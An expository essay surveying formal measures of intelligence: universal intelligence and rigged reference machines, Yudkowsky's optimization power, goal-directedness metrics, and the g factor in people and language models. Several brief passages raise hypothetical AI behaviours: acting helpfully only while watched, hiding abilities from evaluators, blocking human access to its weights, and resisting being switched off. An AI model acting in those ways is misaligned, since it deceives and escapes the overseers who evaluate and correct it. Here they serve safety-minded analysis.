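$$\Upsilon_W(A) = 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875 \qquad \Upsilon_W(B) = 0.25 + 0.1125 + 0.05625 = 0.41875$$

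Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language, since each makes different things easy to write. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments with lists, and one resembling Prolog to environments with logical rules.

Changing the universal computer can change the weights greatly, even though a well-known theorem limits how much it can change complexity. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, switching computers adds at most *c* bits to the complexity of any environment. But some environments may gain all *c* bits and others none, and a gain of *c* bits divides an environment's weight by 2 to the power *c*. Twenty bits can therefore change a weight by a factor of about a million,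 and one bit was enough to reverse the ranking above.

### Rigged reference machines

Hibbard proved that one environment can dominate the measure. For chess, he would construct a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" computes chess and every other working program begins with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. Deep Blue would then score close to the maximum of about one half, while a brilliant agent that lost every game of chess would score almost nothing.

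Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further. They start from any policy a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to a particular world, which behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but pays zero reward for ever once it does anything else. An AIXI that takes its expectations from this machine will do nothing, unless doing nothing promises almost no reward. It never discovers that its fear is groundless, because it would have to act to find out. Leike and Hutter derive three results about intelligence scores:

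- Whatever reference machine a tester uses, there is an AIXI with expectations from another machine that scores as close as one likes to the minimum.
- If one leaves AIXI alone and rigs the test instead, AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. This is a notable concession, since Hutter invented AIXI. The theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but don't show that reasonable ones give very different results. Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, though nobody has found a mathematical rule that picks out the natural machines. Requiring short translation programs between machines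 doesn't exclude the bad ones. A rigged machine can keep AIXI doing nothing as long as AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and about ten extra bits are enough to run an ordinary machine on it.

Pure prediction does not have this problem. A forecaster sees what happens next whatever the forecast was, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent, however, learns nothing about the actions it avoids. One remedy is exploration. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on average whichever reference machine is used, but it has to try actions that, given what it has already observed, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

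In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes more broadly that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until one specifies the tasks, their probabilities, the measure of success and the resources allowed. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make a system lose the label "AGI". This affects a label with a pass mark more than a graded score, because moving one per cent of the probability to other tasks can change an average of scores between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01.

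### From the formula to actual tests

Legg and Hutter distinguish defining intelligence from testing for it, in reply to the complaint that nobody can compute their measure. Mathematicians likewise define randomness as the absence of patterns, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern and their tests for randomness are imperfect.

Legg and Veness built such a test. They generated programs by choosing bits at random, let each program act as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so the sampling already gives shorter programs more weight. Their reference machine was a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They chose a very simple machine because it was practical, and acknowledged that it would favour small abstract puzzles like those in some IQ tests. They discarded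 programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and reversed the rewards in half of the environments so that random behaviour would score zero.

A related line of tests uses sequences. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the bare computer with a small language model, so that programs are instructions in ordinary language. "William I, William II, Henry I" is an easy sequence to continue, because a model that has absorbed human culture needs few bits to encode the instruction "the kings and queens of England". The difficulty of a question, in bits, is the length of the shortest encoded instruction found that gives the answer, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. Counting the steps avoids a weakness of Kolmogorov complexity, under which a short program counts as simple even if it runs for a billion years.

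Every question must also have a single defensible answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because the next letter is c if the rule is "write the *n*th letter *n* times", but d if the rule is "write a once, then each later letter twice".

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The models did worse on questions calculated to be harder (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their abilities on the test agreed fairly well with a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI (0.76). The method can also generate questions that no current model can answer and calculate their difficulty in advance, which would help people track systems more capable than themselves. But it tests prediction, not action. Legg and Hutter criticized an earlier test in the same series for this, as well as a test by W. D. Smith, about which they remarked that success in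 the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### Slow thinkers and lookup tables

Universal intelligence does not account for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should not mention computational limits. They argue that if such limits are an unavoidable part of reality, an agent's success already reflects them. They also argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

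The rat is a good example, but the other half of their reply does not quite work. In their framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for the agent's next action even if it takes a thousand years. A machine that slow could not take control of anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He argues that natural selection has produced impressive designs, but it had 3.85 billion years, and human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do far better.

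Giving every agent the same deadline accounts for time better than dividing each agent's score by the time it takes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) warns that "hyperactive" agents can exploit the division method. An agent that earned 0.1 in a microsecond would score more than 100,000 times higher than one that earned 0.9 in a second. Majumdar's definition includes explicit limits on time, computation and memory.

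An extreme case is a lookup table, a machine that looks up a stored action for each possible history without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Leike and Hutter's work gives some support to this objection. If later rewards count for less, a table of what AIXI would do in its first steps can score almost as high as AIXI. The table would be enormous, since with ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after twenty steps.

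Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent achieves its results. This seems right for the claim that intelligence brings control, since a table with a winning answer to everything people tried would be as hard to stop as a machine that reasoned. A more realistic worry is that an agent could pass a known test using a small table of answers. Testers can guard against that by drawing fresh environments at random, as Legg and Veness do.

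### Whose goal is it?

The formula measures how much reward an agent collects from its environment. Legg and Hutter used reward because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or to most machines, but either can be rewarded for doing a trick. Under this measure, an agent with a firm goal of its own may score badly, however well it can plan. For example, a machine that pursued only paperclips might ignore the reward in every environment without them.

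Leike and Hutter also describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimizes its reward. It gets the lowest possible score, which is just as hard as getting a very high one. A safety evaluator who relied on the score would rank this agent last, although it is as skilled as AIXI and differs only in having the opposite goal.

An agent can be given goals without being given rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a version of AIXI that has its own utility function and receives only observations. The definition needs a technical condition because some utility functions have no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press the button eventually, but at every step it would do better to wait one step longer.

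*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does not specify goals. It measures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible by how many different correct responses a system can give. Somebody still has to decide which responses are correct, so the problem of setting a standard remains. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects that Legg and Hutter's definition already treats intelligence as separable from goals, as the orthogonality thesis does.

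*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI models itself as acting on the world from outside, where nothing can overwrite its policy. This is another limitation, and it matters for safety because studying whether a machine would resist being switched off or rewritten requires a model in which the machine's program is part of the world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed such a framework, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents as a response to AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, including that it has perfect memory and cannot modify itself.

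### Helpless here, or locked in a cell

An agent could do well in most environments and badly in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, but Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

Universal intelligence, when defined with a simple reference machine, is a bad guide to safety. An agent that mastered nearly every environment described by a short program, but could not cope with solid objects or people, would score very high and threaten nobody. A system that was superb at breaking into computers and persuading people, but poor at abstract puzzles, would score low and might be dangerous.

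The obvious fix is to give more weight to environments that resemble the real world. Hibbard recommended programs that use ordinary numbers, as physics does. Legg and Veness considered a reference machine realistic enough that each challenge would come up as often as it does in life, but they thought it would be far harder to build. The resulting measure would no longer be universal, but it would predict more of what people need to know. Researchers would have to avoid weighting environments by how much power success in them brings, since that would settle the claim about control by definition.

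A physicist locked in a cell can achieve very few goals, so by Legg and Hutter's sentence, or Russell's, she seems to have become less intelligent when the door closed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, avoided this result by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Similarly, Yudkowsky would not attribute great intelligence to something that could not build a wooden wagon "if it wanted to, and had hands". Legg and Hutter's formula also avoids the result. It treats the cell as part of one environment and tests every agent in the same environments with the same actions available, so the physicist's score does not depend on where she is.

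Intelligence is harder to separate from resources in a machine than in a person. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) attributes measured intelligence to an algorithm and its hardware together, because the same algorithm achieves less in a given time on slower chips. A prisoner who inherited a fortune would have more resources but the same brain, while a program that got hold of a thousand more processors could either rent them out for money or run on them and think faster.

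## Intelligence as optimization power

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the reward it collects, so an agent with a firm goal of its own can score badly however well it plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure that starts from the agent's own preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, illustrates it with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even if a mechanic shuffled only the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result would be a worse car. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a very small target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky measures the power of a designer, or of anything else that brings about preferred outcomes, by how small a target it hits.

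### Counting outcomes

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Only the order matters, not how much better one outcome is than another.
2. Choose a measure of how much of the space each outcome takes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, one can simply count them.
3. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.
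4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, which gives the optimization power in bits.

For a finite set of outcomes Ω and an achieved outcome *x*, this is:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in } \Omega}$$

Suppose a graduate could end up in any of eight jobs and gets her second favourite. Two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least as good as the one she gets, so she scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves that fraction. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) calculates that a result it would take a million random tries to match is worth 19.9 bits. Bits from independent achievements add up. If the graduate also gets the best of eight flats, worth 3 bits, her total is 5 bits, because a random choice of both would do as well only one time in 32.

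The score depends heavily on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the graduate's friend splits each of the six worse jobs into ten, according to which desk she would sit at. There are then 62 outcomes, and two are still at least as good as hers. Her score rises to log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits, although she has the same job. If the friend instead splits the two best jobs the same way, 20 of the 26 outcomes are at least as good, and she scores only 0.38 bits.

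*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), posted by the researcher Matt MacDermott, avoids counting by using the probability that a result at least this good would have happened without the agent's efforts. If the graduate had a one in four chance of doing this well by default, she scores 2 bits however many desks her friend lists. But somebody has to decide what would have happened by default. One reader of the post argued that this is the whole problem, because a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the default has to reflect that. The choice is harder still for an AI system. Almost everything it achieves counts as optimization if the default is the same machine printing random characters, but much less does if the default is last year's model, which the company would have used instead.

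### How to tell what something wants

Ranking the outcomes requires knowing what the agent prefers, and it is easy to invent preferences after the fact. After 30 coin tosses, one could declare that the coin preferred exactly the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits of optimization power. The economist Robin Hanson raised the general problem in the discussion of *Optimization*: without limits on which preferences are plausible, people can explain any behaviour as optimizing something.

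Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the complete description of what happened. Specifying a particular sequence of 30 coin tosses as the goal takes 30 bits, which is as many as it saves. But if a chess program wins 1,000 games, and a win was as likely as not in each, recording the results would take 1,000 bits. The description "it tries to win and is very good at it" replaces nearly all of those bits and can be used to predict the next game. Yudkowsky adds that a goal is not worth attributing when a simpler description does as well. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be described as doing just that, without attributing a goal to it.

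This avoids circularity, because some observations fix the preferences and others test them. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the method works in practice because most optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than people need to observe them. It would fail for a machine that behaved helpfully while people watched and pursued something else afterwards. The method also makes optimization depend partly on the observer. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published a month after the first essay, Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as it would the moving parts of a machine, without referring to what the human wants.

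### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence more narrowly than optimization power, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The word "efficient" excludes evolution from the definition. Evolution works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it tests designs by building them, and most of them die, whereas an engineer can reject most bad designs by thinking about them. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution a powerful optimization process that is stupid by human standards.

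To measure intelligence, he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if resources are ignored, the best algorithm will usually be one that tries every possibility. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the undivided measure replied that resource use already affects results, because a machine with a deadline achieves nothing if it is still searching when time runs out. This is a fair reply when scoring a particular machine with fixed hardware and a fixed deadline, but it gives no score for the algorithm itself, since the same search does better in ten years than in ten minutes.

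Dividing a process's score by the resources it uses is a poor way to account for those resources. A process that makes *N* random tries and keeps the best hits a target of about one in *N*, so it scores about log₂ *N* bits. A trillion tries score about 40 bits and two trillion score about 41, so doubling the tries nearly halves the score per try, even though the process is no less intelligent. Yudkowsky later compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second target is about a trillion times smaller. He conceded to Hanson that dividing was naive, and was willing to settle for ranking minds by what they achieve with the same resources. Such a ranking gives no number and may leave some pairs of minds unranked.

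It is also unclear what counts as a resource. Uranium is a resource to people who can build a reactor and a rock to everyone else, so a list of a system's resources already depends on what the system can do. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein without being more intelligent. Counting the password as a resource solves this case, but then Einstein's knowledge of physics seems to be a resource too. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts only one resource, the length of the system's description, and defines intelligence as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs divided by that length. For a neural network, the length is the total size of its weights. A developer who doubled a network's size without changing its outputs would halve its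 score without making the network any safer.

Yudkowsky thinks that arguments about risk don't need to consider efficiency. In his view, the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. This seems right, except that a wasteful machine may run out of time or money before it does much. But if optimization power means the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in the world at large, the claim that intelligence brings control is true by definition. The claim could be false if optimization power means bits scored at chess or programming, but then somebody has to show that success at those tasks carries over to the world outside.

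### Ten million alternating bits

The best-known objection to Yudkowsky's measure, raised by a reader called Toby, is that it doesn't track how hard a task is. Suppose a program has to print ten million ones and zeros so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Yet a beginner could write the program in a minute. Now suppose the ten million digits have to form a music file that sounds like a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task is much harder.

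A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* made the same point with two standard problems. The first is to find the number that must be added to another to reach a given total, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find values that make a long logical formula true, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. We can choose examples of each so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator that solves the first then scores as many bits as a machine that solves the second, which is one of the hardest kinds of search problem in computer science.

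Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because a human sees the pattern at once. A searcher that knew nothing about the pattern and could only submit strings and learn whether they were right would find the string harder than the song. He said people are impressed by something more complicated than optimization power, because it includes how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. He also thought it more natural to speak of optimization when a system performs well on many problems.

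The reply is correct about blind search, but it doesn't resolve the problem that matters for safety, which is that a program that scores ten million bits by printing alternating digits might be able to do nothing else. Adding more problems helps, but somebody then has to choose them and decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty with environments.

Bits can also mislead about the size of an effect. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. That can happen when a problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all possible treatments cured 99% of patients, one bit would be enough to find such a treatment, and a hundred more could raise the cure rate by at most one percentage point.

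A more worrying case comes from the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*. A machine's only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power its efforts to confirm that the coin is gone. The machine still scores only about one bit. To notice the danger, an evaluator would have to score its intermediate achievements, such as the shell. Yudkowsky's account allows for this. He remarks that someone who found alien superconducting cables could recognize a superb way of carrying electricity without knowing the aliens' purpose.

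### Attempts at repair

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so the third-best outcome counts the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly worthless. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to use utilities instead. This is awkward because a utility function has no fixed zero or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the score.

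One proposal is to measure every utility from the worst possible outcome, then calculate what share of the default expected utility comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. This measure passes the test about zeros and units, but it depends too much on what the worst outcome is. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10. The best accounts for ten elevenths of the total, so achieving it scores 0.14 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits.

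MacDermott and a colleague then listed what they wanted from a measure. For example, small changes in the situation should not make the score jump, higher expected utility should mean a higher score, and the score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its results. They proved that any measure meeting all six of their formal conditions is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. His measure, which still needs a default, is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good, so an agent gets no credit for wasted effort.

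Measuring optimization over time raises other problems. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one cannot add up ranking positions from different moments. One can take the worst moment or the median, but that introduces another free choice. The meaning of "power" is also unsettled. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, reserves the word for optimization per unit of time, as in physics, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure a total.

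Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at how a system responds to interference instead of measuring how improbable its result is. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If a programmer overwrites the guess while it is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A team of builders will likewise replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if a player moves one slightly, they come to rest somewhere else.

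Flint's definition deals with two cases that the researcher Daniel Filan had raised. A bottle cap keeps water in a very small part of the space the water could occupy, so some definitions would count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's does not, because water taken out of the bottle does not tend to go back in. A person's liver helps that person make money, but it would be odd to call the liver a money-maker. Flint replies that only the whole system of person and economy optimizes, and that asking which part optimizes makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

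A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system too, though a weak one. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over any barrier lets the system overcome many more disturbances. It also makes the system easy to redirect, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill. Flint's approach suits questions about control, because an attempt to switch a machine off is a disturbance that the machine might overcome. The approach gives no single score, so it can't determine which system is the stronger optimizer when one withstands large disturbances of one kind and another withstands small disturbances of many kinds.

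### Measures of goal-directedness

A system can be good at reaching goals but make little effort to reach any. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure goal-directedness separately from capability. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much better one can predict a system's behaviour when one assumes that it has a certain goal.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but is not perfectly skilled at getting it, can predict these odds. Someone who assumes nothing predicts 50%. The score is the average gain in the natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

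$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Universal intelligence, by contrast, gives the lowest possible score to an agent that skilfully avoids reward.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The scores fell as the agents behaved more randomly. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because more behaviors then led to success. This agrees with Yudkowsky's idea that hitting a small target is better evidence of optimization than hitting a large one.

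The result depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. A model pursuing something that nobody thought to measure may score low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a goal, but not a low score as evidence that there is none.

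*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from skill more directly. It compares a model's performance with what the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1. Suppose random behaviour earns 20 points on a task and full use would earn 60. If the model earns 50, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower, but it still scores 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. Calculating the score requires knowing what the model can do, which is difficult to find out if the model is hiding some of its abilities.

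*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. These are serious obstacles to discovering everything a system wants, but they matter less to an evaluator with a specific question. One of the paper's own examples is a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. An evaluator can test for that behaviour without deciding whether the model wants to protect these weights in particular or to avoid interference in general.

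### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition of intelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Soares call something intelligent if it predicts what will happen and steers events towards some outcomes instead of others, however it works inside.

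Predictions can be scored fairly objectively if the scoring rule is chosen carefully. Suppose the sky is blue on 80% of days and grey on the rest. If a trainer scores a machine by the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, accurate forecasts average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Always giving blue a probability of 100% averages 0.8, so training would make the machine overconfident. If the trainer uses the logarithm of the probability instead, accurate forecasts score best, because certainty about a wrong answer loses infinitely many points. The total score is also the same whether the trainer asks about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness separately or as a single question. Developers use this logarithmic rule to train AI systems to predict.

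Two minds that become very good at prediction will tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but two that become very good at steering can still pursue different outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. People can check the probabilities against events, but they have no comparable way to show that a utility function is wrong.

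The 2008 measure already placed no limits on preferences. The later account adds a reason to expect trouble in training. More data and computing power tend to correct a machine's mistaken predictions, because predictions can be checked against what happens. They do not correct what the machine steers toward in the same way, because there is no simple, cheat-proof score for whether it is steering where people want. This is a claim about engineering, and evidence from real systems could count against it. The theorem cannot establish it, because the theorem takes the utility function as given and leaves open which utility functions a well-informed mind could have. Someone who thinks that knowing enough about the world would change what a mind wants can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about scoring predictions.

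Separating prediction from steering also makes it harder to place machines and people on one scale. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any person, and Stockfish steers chessboards better than any person, but there is no common unit for comparing the two abilities. Even a single score for prediction depends on which questions someone chooses, because a system that forecasts clouds better than its rival may be worse at forecasting what a voter will believe.

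Yudkowsky and Soares do not think developers could stay safe by building machines that only predict, because making good predictions involves steering. To predict how some unfamiliar material behaves, a machine may have to plan an experiment, notice halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and find a way to get them.

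## Intelligence as the general factor g

Vocabulary and arithmetic, like prediction and steering, have no common unit, so psychologists give the same tests to many people and look at how the scores vary together. People who know more words than average also tend to be better at spatial puzzles and at remembering things, although the tests don't require this. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, accounts for these correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" has had this technical meaning ever since, and that AI researchers have mostly debated the phrase without referring to that meaning.

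### From test scores to g

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect agreement). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Given such correlations, psychologists look for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. This total, called the first principal component, is the simplest version of *g*.

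Suppose that 1,000 people take four tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. A psychologist first rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The correlations then form this table:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four tests play identical parts, so the first component gives them equal weights. Its variance is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.8. The total variance of the four tests is 4, so the first component accounts for 2.8/4, or 70%. Three smaller components account for 10% each. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is:

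$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, so 70% is a little less impressive than it sounds. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance the tests share and gives 60% for the same scores. Comparing percentages from the two methods is therefore risky.

Suppose one woman's rescaled scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 4. Totals in this population have a standard deviation of 3.35, so her *g* score is 4/3.35, or about 1.2. If the totals follow a bell curve, she is ahead of about 88% of the people tested. The score compares her with the other people tested and doesn't measure how much of any ability she has. Among champion test-takers, the same answers might put her below average. If everybody's raw scores doubled, every *g* score would stay the same. A million identical copies of one brilliant program would have no *g*, because there would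 be no differences between them to correlate.

According to Ilić and Gignac, researchers have found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer as well as in people. Each factor describes differences within one species. A dog's rank among dogs can't be used to compare the dog with a person, so *g* cannot provide the scale from mouse to human to machine that Chalmers's definition of superintelligence requires.

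### One ability or a hundred

Hardly anyone disputes that human test scores correlate, but there is disagreement about why. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity in the mind that causes it. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

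In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. Suppose people have 100 uncorrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will then share about 36 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Four of these tests would give a first component with 70% of the variance, as in the example above.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi revived this argument in a 2007 essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*. He added that when all the correlations are positive, every test necessarily contributes positively to the first component. Finding such a component in another set of tests is therefore no evidence for a single cause.

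Defenders of *g* reply that it is too stable and too useful to be an accident. Krakauer reports that *g* scores from independently constructed sets of tests, apparently of different abilities, correlate above 0.95. The scores also help predict how people do at school and at work. But we would expect stability on Thomson's account too, because a large set of tests draws on nearly all of the 100 abilities, so the totals from two large sets will nearly agree. These findings are good evidence that a *g* score measures something real about a person. On Thomson's account, this would be the average level of her many abilities.

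Other explanations of *g* involve no single cause. In mutualism, abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words and then reads better. In process overlap theory, people use some of the same mental processes on different tests. Krakauer quotes a view on which *g* summarizes a system without causing anything in it. Similarly, a rise in a price index doesn't cause bread to cost more.

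The difference matters for the claim that intelligence can be used to increase itself. If a single capacity caused *g*, increasing that capacity in a machine would make the machine better at everything, including designing machines. If *g* instead arose from Thomson's 100 abilities, increasing one of them by a standard deviation would raise a test score by only 0.13 standard deviations, and only on the 60% of tests that use it.

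### The general factor in language models

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between the tasks was 0.56.

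Ilić and Gignac used many more models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 from Hugging Face in March 2024 and discarded near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They had expected to find four narrower factors like those in people, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and the *ADELE technical blog* describes the conflict between one general factor and Burnell's three as a sign that researchers don't yet have such a set for AI.

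The length and verbal content of the tests explain some, but not all, of the difference from humans. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give less noisy scores. On the six shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also all in words, and human verbal tests correlate with one another at about 0.55 to 0.60.

Later studies also found one dominant factor, but the share of variance it explains differs between them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer collected 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark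 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number, and found that the first component explained only about half. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, and its benchmarks include video, computer use and a factory-building game as well as text questions. This greater variety probably explains some of the lower figure.

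Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker component. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the drop may be due to which models he included.

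He also argues that abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor. Once he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of trade-offs than it seems, because removing a component to which five tests contribute almost equally produces an average correlation of around −0.25 even if no abilities trade off. Each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one test must have a negative one on another.

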